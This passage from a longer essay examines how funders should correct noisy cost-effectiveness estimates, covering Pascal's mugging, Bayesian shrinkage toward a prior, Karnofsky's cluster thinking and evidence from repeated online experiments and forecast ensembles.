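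In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan keep standard decision theory and argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's offer if there are many other possibilities symmetrical to it. This resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that a god who rewards belief is no more credible than other gods with other demands. Their argument seems less useful against estimates for backup food. A plan to feed people after a nuclear war could fail or do harm, but there is no obvious reason to think it is as likely to starve them as to feed them.

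### Planning for one's own optimism

A person who maximizes expected value can also prepare for errors in their own estimates. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story as a dialogue between Pascal and a friend, Arnauld. Pascal has just given up his wallet, worth 1 unit to him, for a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days of happy life, each worth 1 unit. He calculates that the offer was worth 100 units, and he is delighted. Arnauld asks how he plans to respond to the muggers he may meet tomorrow, given that he could misjudge their honesty.

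In a simple version of Pascal's mugging, half of all muggers have, on the evidence, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell the two kinds apart, so he guesses at random. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a reward with an expected value of 1.5 days by that estimate. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. But the average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses, so the offer is worth only about 0.75 days, less than the wallet. Pascal should therefore decide today to refuse that offer tomorrow, even though he will want to accept it then.

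If Pascal guesses a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are worth more than 7,500 units at the average probability. So Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and accept offers from those who seem especially dishonest. He finds this bizarre, but a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and to be consistent he has to correct errors in both directions.

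Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them when the time comes and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees for this simple case. But real people can judge honesty to some extent, so they should adjust their beliefs somewhat, and they can adjust too much or too little. An analyst correcting a cost-effectiveness estimate can make the same mistake.

Russell also gives a reason to expect overestimates of very small probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and someone is equally likely to guess 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁴. The average guess is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost four times the true value, even though the errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude. But to decide how much to discount a particular guess, Pascal needs the average true probability among cases where he would make that guess, which also depends on how widely the true probabilities vary. If they span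 many orders of magnitude, the few high ones raise that average and can offset much of the discount.

Arnauld then imagines people in the 21st century choosing between nets that ward off fevers and "magical machines" that would help far more people if they worked. He advises them to scale down their estimates for the machines if they expect to overestimate the chance of success. A foundation could do so by setting the discount before it knows which program will rank first. But the discount is always finite, so a large enough promised benefit will still outweigh it. In the simple case, Pascal should halve the value of an offer when he guesses 10⁻¹⁶. The offer that cost him his wallet would still be worth about 50 units, and he should plan to accept it again.

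## The case for shrinking every estimate toward a prior

Pascal's plan to scale down tempting offers needs a rule for how much to discount them. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount, which depends on how reliable the estimate is and how much the programs' true values vary. Advocates of shrinkage want funders to apply this rule, or an informal version of it, to every estimate before ranking programs.

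### The rule for bell curves

The prior here is a bell curve that describes the true values of programs of a given kind. Its variance measures how much those values differ. The errors in the estimates are independent of the true values and average zero.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value by the probability of getting the observed estimate if that value were correct. With two bell curves, the product has the shape of another bell curve. It peaks at the value v that makes this sum as small as possible:

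(v − prior mean)² ÷ prior variance + (estimate − v)² ÷ error variance.

The first term grows as v moves away from the prior mean, and the second grows as v moves away from the estimate. At the minimum, the two pulls balance:

(v − prior mean) ÷ prior variance = (estimate − v) ÷ error variance.

Solving for v gives the posterior mean:

final value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

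The denominator of the shrinkage weight, w, is the variance of the estimates, so w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between programs. In the earlier comparison, this formula gives program A a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 80 percent, and program B a weight of 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 20 percent.

The posterior variance is w times the error variance, so the careful study of A reduces the standard deviation of the funder's belief from 10 to 4.5, while the rough model of B reduces it only to 8.9.

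### Why the expected disappointment disappears

If the prior is right, the shrunken estimates are complete expectations of the kind described earlier, so the top-ranked program's estimate is correct on average. Suppose thirty programs have true values that average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate averages 228 lives, but that program saves 183 on average. The shrinkage weight is 0.8, which reduces the estimate of 228 to almost exactly 183.

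A funder has a program's estimate but doesn't know its true value. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, show that for a given estimate, the shrunken figure is right on average and the raw one is too high. Shrinkage can look like a bias to someone who starts from the true value, because a program that really saves 250 lives would have raw estimates that average 250 and shrunken estimates that average only 200.

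Van Zwet and Cator argue that people who look only at striking results need shrinkage to reduce bias, although statisticians often describe shrinkage as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. They prove that, among results above a threshold, raw estimates exaggerate effect sizes more and more as the threshold rises, while the average error in the shrunken estimates goes to zero.

How well shrinkage works depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people who know little tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which corrects only part of the curse. Suppose the errors in the example have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 50, so that the correct weight is 0.2. A funder who believes the true values also have a standard deviation of 200 will use a weight of 0.5. The highest of the thirty estimates averages 457 lives, so the funder will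 expect 228 on average and get 91. If the funder instead assumes a standard deviation of 50 for the true values, it will expect only 27 lives and get the same 91, and it might reject a program that deserved the money.

Smith and Winkler handle an uncertain prior mean with a hierarchical model, which treats the mean as another unknown and updates it using all the estimates. Each estimate then moves toward a weighted average of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Gelman and his colleagues used the same kind of model in their 2007 paper, according to *The optimizer's curse*. As Ben-Haim points out, the analyst still needs a source for the spread of true values and the spread of errors.

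### The same rule in orders of magnitude

For estimates that multiply many uncertain factors, the rule works better on logarithms. Converting the result back gives

final median = prior median × (estimate ÷ prior median)^w.

The weight w now multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and the prior median. An estimate of 1,000 times the median is three orders of magnitude above it. Shrinkage reduces that estimate to about 32 times the median (1.5 orders of magnitude) at w = 0.5 and about 4 times (0.6 orders) at w = 0.2.

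An analyst can calculate w from the widths, in orders of magnitude, of the 90 percent intervals for the true values and the errors. If those widths are two and four, w is 2² ÷ (2² + 4²) = 0.2.

A funder who ranks by expected value needs the mean instead. The table below gives medians and means as multiples of the prior median. It is for an estimate of 1,000 times that median when the true values span a factor of 100.

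| 90% interval of the error spans | w | Final median | Final mean | Mean without a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 251 | 306 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 32 | 52 | 2,660 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 8.4 | 17 | 9,060 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 50,000 |

The last column is calculated as if the interval around the estimate were everything the funder believes, as in the earlier lognormal examples. In those examples, more uncertainty raises the mean without limit. With a prior, more uncertainty brings the mean down toward the prior mean, which is 2.7 here. To avoid counting the same doubt twice, the funder has to know whether the analyst's interval already includes the prior.

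### Karnofsky's objection to literal estimates

Karnofsky made the best-known argument for shrinkage in philanthropy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to donors who multiply a series of guesses, admit that the result is very rough, and act on it anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. Even after assuming that a charity wastes 75 percent of its money, they may conclude that the remaining value is excellent.

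In a 2010 exchange with GiveWell, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, defended the charity Deworm the World using a discounted estimate. He assumed that 26 percent of its spending achieved nothing, which raised its cost per year of healthy life from $3.40 to $4.60, still an excellent figure. This discount accounts for waste by the charity but not for possible errors in the $3.40 estimate.

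Karnofsky thinks that taking very uncertain estimates literally has absurd consequences. If you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, you would have to let the child drown. Charities would also have a reason to hide details that might lower a donor's estimate. And donors would see little reason to pay for an investigation when they need one most, which is when a program seems far better than everything else on thin evidence.

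His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews that average 5 stars, and the other has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The site BeerAdvocate used a formula that handles such cases:

score = v ÷ (v + 10) × the beer's average rating + 10 ÷ (v + 10) × 3.66,

where v is the number of reviews and 3.66 was the average for all beers on the site. This amounts to giving every beer ten average reviews to start with. A beer with a single 5-star review scores 3.78, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. If the restaurants were beers, the one with three perfect reviews would score 3.97 and the other 4.70.

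The beer formula is the shrinkage rule with w = v ÷ (v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. The error variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, so the 10 implies that the variance of true quality across beers is a tenth of the variance of individual reviews of one beer. BeerAdvocate did not justify choosing 10. Karnofsky recalls that the site once used a higher number, and that lowering it moved little-known beers with high ratings above the mainstream beers that had topped the list.

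A cost-effectiveness estimate has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the general case. Amodei derived the rule given above for two bell curves. Karnofsky illustrated it with an estimate of 10 and a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the final value is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the final value is about 0.1.

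When Karnofsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to these charts. He said that the prior and the evidence could not both be right, and that someone who saw such a result should admit confusion instead of averaging the two. With an error of 1, an estimate of 10 or more would occur less than once in a trillion cases. Another reader replied that the charts were artificial examples meant to make the adjustment visible. That is a fair defense of the charts, but in real decisions an estimate that far from the prior is still a reason to check both before averaging them.

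Karnofsky also opposes multiplying an optimistic estimate by 1, 10 or 20 percent to be conservative. The right discount depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is, and how far apart they are. If a donor cuts every estimate by 90 percent, the ranking does not change.

### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky applies the rule to a version of the mugging in which the mugger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless the victim hands over $10.

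In Karnofsky's model, the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a certain action is worth X. The claim is so rough that the true figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so he gives the error a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage weight is then 1 ÷ (1 + X²), and the final value is

X ÷ (X² + 1).

In Karnofsky's model, a claimed value of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of a million to about a millionth. A mugger who exaggerates beyond 1 therefore makes the threat less persuasive. By contrast, a donor who assumed a 0.01 percent chance that the claim of a million was true would value it at 100.

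This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. Karnofsky defends that assumption in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (November 2011). He thinks that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the program is no better than average should stay the same however high the estimate is. If an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, that chance is always 16 percent. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it grows so quickly. He suggested a standard deviation of X/2 or the square root of X instead.

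| Standard deviation of the error | Final value of a claim of X | What happens as X grows |
|---|---|---|
| X | X ÷ (1 + X²) | peaks at 0.5, then falls toward 0 |
| X/2 | 4X ÷ (4 + X²) | peaks at 1, then falls toward 0 |
| √X | X ÷ (1 + X) | rises toward 1 and never falls |
| always 10 | X ÷ 101 | rises without limit |

Halving the error only moves the peak in the adjusted estimate, but with Ord's square root there is no peak. If the error grows more slowly than the square root of the claim, the mugger can outweigh any alternative by promising enough. The prior already makes enormous values improbable. The best reason to assume that the error also grows with the claim is that a very high result from a quick calculation is itself a sign of a mistake.

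On a logarithmic scale, the final value falls as claims get larger only if the number of orders of magnitude in the error grows with the claim. If the error is merely proportional to the claim, the estimate is typically wrong by the same factor whatever its size, so w stays constant and the final value keeps rising. At w = 0.2, a claim of 1,000 times the prior median shrinks to about 4 times that median, a claim of a million times to about 16 times, and a claim of 10¹⁸ times to about 4,000 times. Karnofsky's formula therefore shows that a funder can reject extravagant claims without ignoring small probabilities, but it does not show that every reasonable prior justifies rejecting them.

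The same follow-up post considers what happens when several independent estimates, all equally rough, agree on X. With K of them, the error variance falls to X² ÷ K and the final value becomes K × X ÷ (K + X²). This value peaks at √K ÷ 2, when X = √K. The final value can therefore be at most 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four, and 5 with a hundred. When good evidence is scarce, a donor gains more by checking a moderately high estimate in new ways than by finding a higher one.

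Karnofsky warns that formal estimates of the same program are rarely independent, because they tend to use the same data and make the same simplifications. He prefers to look for places where a charity's story could be false, and compares this to investigative journalism. He also doubts that anyone can write down a good prior for charities, and says he trusts his intuitions more than the formula.

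### Grounded and speculative programs

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested the rule in a simulation with a known prior. A charity evaluator compares 30 programs by the lives they save per million dollars. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. In the first version, the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives, or roughly 25 percent. The evaluator still picked the best program slightly more than half the time.

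In the second version, 15 programs are "grounded", with errors of 50, and 15 are "speculative", with errors of 200. The true values have the same distribution in both groups. An evaluator who picked the program with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the time, the chosen program was worse than the top-rated program in the other group.

The rule gives grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones a weight of 0.2, so a speculative program needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. With these weights, the evaluator chose a grounded program about 90 percent of the time and picked the better finalist about 75 percent of the time. The simulation's assumptions imply the following averages.

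| How the evaluator chooses | Average lives saved per million dollars |
|---|---|
| Highest speculative estimate | 78 |
| Highest estimate of any kind | 89 |
| Highest grounded estimate | 155 |
| Highest final value after shrinkage | 157 |

An evaluator who always knew the best program would save 204 lives. Shrinkage saves about three quarters more lives than following the raw estimates, but only slightly more than ignoring the speculative programs. The speculative and grounded programs are equally good on average, so the grounded ones' only advantage is that their estimates make the best programs easier to find.

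The result would be very different if the speculative programs' true values had a standard deviation of 400 and their errors stayed at 200. Their weight would then be 0.8, the same as for the grounded programs, and the top-rated speculative program would save about 620 lives on average, four times as many as the top-rated grounded one. As titotal emphasizes, if one group has twice the error of another but its true values also vary twice as much, both should get the same weight. The discount should therefore depend on the size of the error relative to the spread of true values, not on uncertainty alone.

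The prior mean matters too. titotal points out that you can be extremely certain that buying yourself an Xbox will save no lives. A precise estimate of a useless program should rank below a vague estimate of a promising one, and it will if each estimate shrinks toward the average for its own kind of program.

### Shrinkage in online experiments

Technology companies can test shrinkage empirically because they run thousands of experiments and can repeat some of them. In a typical experiment, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users, compares them with a control group, and launches the feature if the measured effect is large enough. This selection inflates the estimates for launched features. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples and compared how well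 three methods predicted the second result from the first.

| Method | Average error in predicting the repeat (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 |
| The same prior for every experiment | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12 percent, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21 percent. The second results also contained noise that no method could have predicted, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger.

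The hybrid method widens the prior for experiments with extreme results. If the error and the usual prior both have a variance of 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, while the hybrid method turns 2 into 1.1 and 10 into 9.6. Karnofsky treats the mugger in the opposite way, giving a higher claim less weight. The difference makes sense because a randomized experiment has a measured error that need not grow with the result. An extreme experimental result therefore suggests an unusually effective feature, whereas one from a chain of guesses may only suggest a mistake in the chain.

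In a longer paper under the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on simulated experiments. When the prior was right, ordinary shrinkage removed the bias from selection, whatever threshold an effect had to pass. It shrank too much when the true effects were larger on average than the prior assumed. When extreme effects were much more common than under a bell curve, it could do worse than no shrinkage. The hybrid method beat the raw estimates in both cases.

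Even a correct prior doesn't account for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues contrast a company that tests many different changes with one that tests a single change many times and looks only at the successful tests. The first company's posterior needs no further correction, but the second company's results all concern the same true effect, and its analyst has to allow for the failed tests it left out. A funder would face the second problem if an analyst built five models of one program and showed only the most favorable.

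The best correction also depends on what the decision maker wants to know. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections other than a fixed prior in simulated experiments. When the treatments had similar effects, choosing the winner with one part of the data and valuing it with another gave the least biased forecast. When the effects differed a lot, the raw estimate did best. The raw estimates were also the best guide for picking a treatment, but in the basic model the estimates for all treatments were equally noisy.

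## The case for weighing several models and capping the uncertain ones

Shrinkage requires a number for everything a funder believes about a program. Karnofsky, who trusted his intuitions more than the formula, described a looser method, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* in June 2014. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply together. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one favors, and weighs these conclusions, limiting the influence of the uncertain ones.

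### Vaccines or space colonization

Karnofsky compares two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research that might improve the odds of space colonization.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives A saves per dollar. They halve the figure because the charity may understate its costs and the studies may overstate the benefits, then halve it again for doubts about the organization's competence. For B, they multiply the increase in the odds of colonization by the number of lives colonization would be worth, then divide by the cost. They cut the result by 95 percent because it is so speculative, by 75 percent for doubts about competence, by 80 percent because experts seem to prefer A, and by another 95 percent because charities like A have a better track record.

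These discounts leave A with a quarter of its original estimate and B with one 8,000th. B still ranks above A, as it does in Karnofsky's example, if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's. That ratio is easy to reach when the benefit is a future with trillions of people.

A cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The calculation for A gives a good result and is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts strongly in A's favor. B's result is better but so uncertain that it counts only weakly in B's favor. Expert opinion, the track record of similar charities and the quality of the organization all favor A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident in each of them, so the cluster thinker chooses A. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another would get no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

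Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean the chance that a conclusion would stay the same if the person who reached it had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. A companion page, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), compares two bets that each have a 50 percent chance of paying $100, one on a fair coin and the other on whether a little-known business will go public. Both have an expected value of $50, but only the estimate for the coin is robust. An investor who has lost money on two thirds of past bets has reason to doubt the estimate for the business, and might sensibly accept only the coin bet.

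Under a related idea he calls "regression to normality," the stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be. One way to apply this is to treat "conventional wisdom is correct" as another perspective with its own weight. But a robust enough expected-value calculation outweighs all the other perspectives, and both styles then lead to the same choice.

### Reasons to limit an uncertain argument

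When an estimate multiplies many probabilities together, one bad guess can make the result badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions that he considered 50 to 80 percent likely each. If the true probability of just one of them were 1 in 100,000, his result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a condition could cause an equally large error.

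Karnofsky thinks such errors usually favor unusual actions, because overlooked conditions and inflated probabilities both make a plan look more likely to work. Correcting them would therefore tend to favor the ordinary option. His view is plausible for plans with many steps that must all succeed, but analysts can also overlook benefits or other routes to success.

He also argues that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one of them dominate. He writes that if one component of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, the likely cause would be a coding error.

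The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined predictions from many research teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, report that teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts because of software errors, bad assumptions or anomalies in the data. The Hub switched from averages to medians in July 2020. The more extreme a forecast is, the further it pulls an average, but it affects a median only through which side of the middle it falls on.

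Giving more weight to teams with better records was harder, because some teams fell from among the best to among the worst within weeks. Such weights could help where good performance was stable, and in November 2021 the Hub adopted them for deaths. A review in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) of methods for combining forecasts quotes a study that found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights.

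This is good evidence for limiting outliers when the aim is an accurate forecast, but weaker evidence for limiting them when choosing grants. The Hub could check its forecasts within weeks, and a median forecast can be accurate most of the time while missing the rare cases that contribute most to an expected value.

Karnofsky's other arguments concern what the calculation leaves out. He expects most of a donation's effects to come from factors nobody has listed, and thinks expert opinion often predicts which conclusion the missing arguments would support. In his view, an amateur stock trader should assume that their tips are worthless, however convincing, because better-informed people have already set the price. Similarly, a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height should ignore it, because they would use the same impaired judgment to decide how much to discount it.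 He admits that the drunkenness comparison applies less to people who reason unusually well, but adds that many people overestimate how well they reason.

He also worries that a single overriding goal can justify serious harm, and gives violence in the name of Marxism as an example. He argues that worse means should require a more robust case for the ends. Sequence thinkers also tend to keep debating the one or two numbers that dominate their models, such as the value of space colonization, and these are often the hardest to learn more about.

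GiveWell still accepted much of this reasoning in 2023. It considers expert opinion and track records without always converting them into the units of its cost-effectiveness estimates. The people it consulted in finance and philanthropy said they would never base a decision entirely on a quantitative model. But GiveWell regards its cost-effectiveness estimates as the most important perspective.

### The same choice under three rules

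Suppose option A is worth exactly 1 unit per dollar and a funder has four models of option B. The first is a long chain of guesses. Its estimate for B is 100,000 units per dollar, with a 90 percent interval spanning eight orders of magnitude. The other three are based on different evidence, one each on expert opinion, the record of similar programs, and a small trial. Their estimates are all one third of a unit per dollar, each with an interval spanning two orders of magnitude.

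The funder could calculate a single expected value by treating the models as rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is correct. If each has a 25 percent chance of being correct, B has an expected value of about 25,000. B ranks above A unless the funder gives the chain less than a 1 in 150,000 chance of being correct.

Shrinkage on a logarithmic scale treats the four models as independent, noisy measurements of the same value. Each model's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its interval width, so each sturdier model gets 16 times the chain's weight, and the chain gets 1/49 of the total. If the errors are lognormal, B has a median of 0.43 and a mean of 0.59, and A ranks higher.

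To cap the votes, the funder might give each sturdier model one vote and the chain at most a quarter of a vote. A then wins 3 to 0.25. The table shows what happens if the chain's estimate changes but its interval still spans eight orders of magnitude.

| Chain's estimate of B | Expected-value sum | Mean after shrinkage | Votes for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75 | 0.49 | 3 to 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 0.59 | 3 to 0.25 |
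| 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | 3 to 0.25 |

Shrinkage makes the funder very resistant to large claims, but B's mean still exceeds A's value once the chain's estimate passes about 10¹⁶. With capped votes, no estimate is large enough to put B ahead of A.

Better evidence changes the shrunken figure much more than a bigger claim does. If research narrowed the chain's interval to two orders of magnitude but left its estimate at 100,000, B's mean would rise from 0.59 to about 10.

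Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) makes the same point with an investment. Bob asks his friend Alice to put $1,000 into his plan for a smartphone operating system. She guesses he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion, which would make her stake worth $20,000 on average. An estimate based on the record of similar investors is $1,454, and one based on the opinions of two friends is $500. Combining the three estimates, allowing for the uncertainty of each, gives a median of $960.

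Karnofsky then raises the first estimate to $10⁵⁰ and makes it correspondingly more uncertain. The combined median falls slightly, to $896. If Alice instead becomes 80 percent sure that the first model's figure should be at least $10,000, the median rises to $6,569. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment on the GiveWell post that the example presented medians as expected values. Karnofsky then published the means, which follow the same pattern: $5,289 originally, $5,310 with the $10⁵⁰ estimate and $11,674 with the more robust model.

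### How much of this is shrinkage

Shrinkage reproduces several features of cluster thinking. It gives uncertain models less weight, and a prior centered on ordinary results has much the same effect as regression to normality. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a donor hears that a gift would save 10⁵⁰ lives and guesses that the claim has a one in a million chance of being true, so the expected value seems to be 10⁴⁴ lives. If the donor is so unsure of the probability that the expected value could be almost anything from zero to 10⁴⁹, the estimate will barely change the view they formed from ordinary donations. The same donor could still pay $1 for a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives if that chance were reliably known.

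He warns against reading this as a rule that uncertain events are improbable. A funder can be very unsure about a probability that is in fact high. He also considers preventing global catastrophes a promising cause, partly because taking precautions against the worst imaginable threats is a sensible rule even without precise estimates.

Ordinary shrinkage does not reproduce the cap on uncertain models. As with Pascal's mugger, a large enough claim can still determine the result unless its error grows fast enough with its size, as Karnofsky assumed it did in Alice's case.

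A different assumption about errors can produce something closer to a cap. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, generated 20 data points scattered around a straight line and then moved the last one further and further away. In a model with bell-curve errors, the outlying point kept pulling the estimated line toward it. Its pull stayed limited when the errors were instead assumed to follow a Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails allow for occasional huge errors. However, this second model gives a less precise estimate when there are no outliers.

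If the chain in the worked example had such heavy-tailed errors and the other models did not, an extreme enough estimate from the chain would have almost no effect. B's mean would return to 0.46, its value without the chain, much as the meaningless spreadsheet result in the earlier example left the funder with its prior average. This still differs from a capped vote, which ignores the size of the estimate, because the chain's influence first rises with its estimate and then falls.

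A funder using cluster thinking can also weigh perspectives that don't imply any particular value. For example, the funder can favor Charity A for being better organized without estimating how many lives that saves. The funder can choose A without deciding how likely or how valuable space colonization is.

Nick Beckstead raised a problem with the formula on the companion page, which weights each model by the inverse of its variance. Suppose one model puts a program's value at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another puts it at 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula gives 1,089. Beckstead thought this was far too close to the first model's estimate. Karnofsky considered it reasonable because the first model is so much more certain. But 1,089 is about nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second, so at least one of the models must be badly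 wrong. Cotton-Barratt, like Yudkowsky before him, saw such a conflict as a reason to recheck the assumptions.

### Hidden weights and real emergencies

Cluster thinkers rarely state how much weight each perspective gets, so a person can choose an option first and adjust the weights to fit. Helen Toner said in the comments that answering each refuted argument with a new one looks a lot like rationalization. Beckstead worried about doing this himself, since with ten arguments for a view he could dismiss the loss of any one. Karnofsky agreed that cluster thinking and rationalization are hard to tell apart and said he often mistakes each for the other. He added that sequence thinkers can also rationalize by guessing convenient numbers, although others can at least see those numbers. GiveWell admits that it has no settled way to weigh outside considerations consistently across grants.

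Separate perspectives may also have a common source, which a count of their votes would not reveal. The experts may favor A because of its track record, and the same experts may have run the small trial. In the extreme case, the three sturdier models in the worked example would count as only one. B's mean after shrinkage would then be 1.8 instead of 0.59, enough to put B ahead of A, although B's median would still be only 0.70. A commenter, Colin Rust, supplied a version of Karnofsky's formula that allows for such overlap, but using it requires knowing how closely the models' errors are related.

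Robert Wiblin objected that a cap can hide a change in what is at stake. If people believed the solar system was all there is, a charity that promotes space colonization could get the top score for potential impact, 5 out of 5, but lose to another charity on other grounds. If astronomers then discovered that the universe was 10²² times larger, the score would still be 5 out of 5 and the charity would still lose. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails where the stakes are highest, so it could do worse on average.

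Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might well leave the decision unchanged. But the larger figure comes from astronomers' measurements of the universe, so the potential benefit grows without becoming any less certain. His reply would make sense if the figure came from another guess. In the worked example, raising the chain's estimate by 22 orders of magnitude with no change in its error would put B ahead under shrinkage, while a fixed cap would ignore the increase.

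In a more practical example, Beckstead argued that several confident but trivial considerations, such as that an action would be rude or against company policy, shouldn't outweigh an uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown. Likewise, a well-run and transparent opera charity shouldn't beat an average vaccination charity merely by scoring well on more criteria. Karnofsky answered that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can get but doesn't determine it. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can decide the matter alone. Only extremely uncertain arguments must always get little weight. This answers the opera example, but a real but unprecedented emergency might look extremely uncertain until it was too late to act.

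Another objection is that the advantages credited to cluster thinking may just be those of a better model. Someone might dismiss a modest policy success because it seems useless without a second, harder reform. A cluster thinker might value it anyway, because it could turn out to help by itself. But a single causal model can include that possibility too, with its own probability. The person who dismissed the policy left that possibility out, and using several crude models doesn't guarantee that one of them will include it.

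Carl Shulman suggested in the comments that enormous differences between causes often arise because an analyst counts the effects on future generations for one cause and ignores them for another. If the analyst made the most ambitious plausible case for both, the gap would probably not be ten orders of magnitude. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gap but was unsure by how much, since estimates of the long-term effects of a program such as bed nets are extremely uncertain. Cluster thinking had made him skeptical of huge differences before he had considered such effects, which he took as a sign that this way of thinking makes more allowance for error.

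### Where sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky believes the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. People who rely on conventional wisdom can reject a good new idea before examining it. An explicit chain of reasoning shows them where the idea leads and which step to dispute, and helps them notice differences of scale that they tend to miss by intuition. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including the potential gains from letting workers move between countries and some arguments about global catastrophic risks. He had taken them for naive chains of logic, but their advocates had investigated the individual steps more thoroughly than he realized.

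He therefore prefers sequence thinking for exploring and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He makes an exception for some new ideas that are promising but probably flawed. Supporting an organization built on such an idea can be worthwhile if the organization will test and improve it and the support doesn't crowd out better bets. GiveWell's first recommendations, in 2006 and 2007, used cost-per-life figures that turned out to be too optimistic. Donors who followed those recommendations did less good directly than they expected, but they helped GiveWell gain influence while it improved its methods.

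## Whether the prior and the size of the error can be known

The shrinkage formula requires the spread of the programs' true values and the spread of the errors in their estimates. A funder sees only the estimates, whose spread combines the two, so people who accept the formula can still disagree about whether anyone can use it.

Suppose a funder's estimates average zero lives per million dollars and have a standard deviation of 112. True values with a standard deviation of 100 and errors with a standard deviation of 50 would produce this spread, or the reverse, because 100² + 50² is about 112². The correct weight on an estimate is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so an estimate of 250 lives should become either 200 or 50. Estimating more programs in the same way would measure the total spread more precisely, but it would not show how much of it comes from error.

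### Measuring everything twice

A second, independent estimate of every program would separate variation in true value from variation due to error, because better programs tend to score high both times, while a lucky error seldom happens twice. If the two estimates are T + e₁ and T + e₂, where T is the true value and the errors are independent, their covariance equals the variance of T. If both rounds are equally noisy, the variance of their difference is twice the error variance, and their correlation is the shrinkage weight, 0.8 or 0.2 in the example.

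Companies that run thousands of online experiments can easily estimate both the prior and the size of the error. They estimate the error in each result from the variation among users, then subtract the average error variance from the variance of the results to get the variance of the true effects. They can check the answer by repeating some experiments, as Meta did. Replicated medical trials allow the same calculation.

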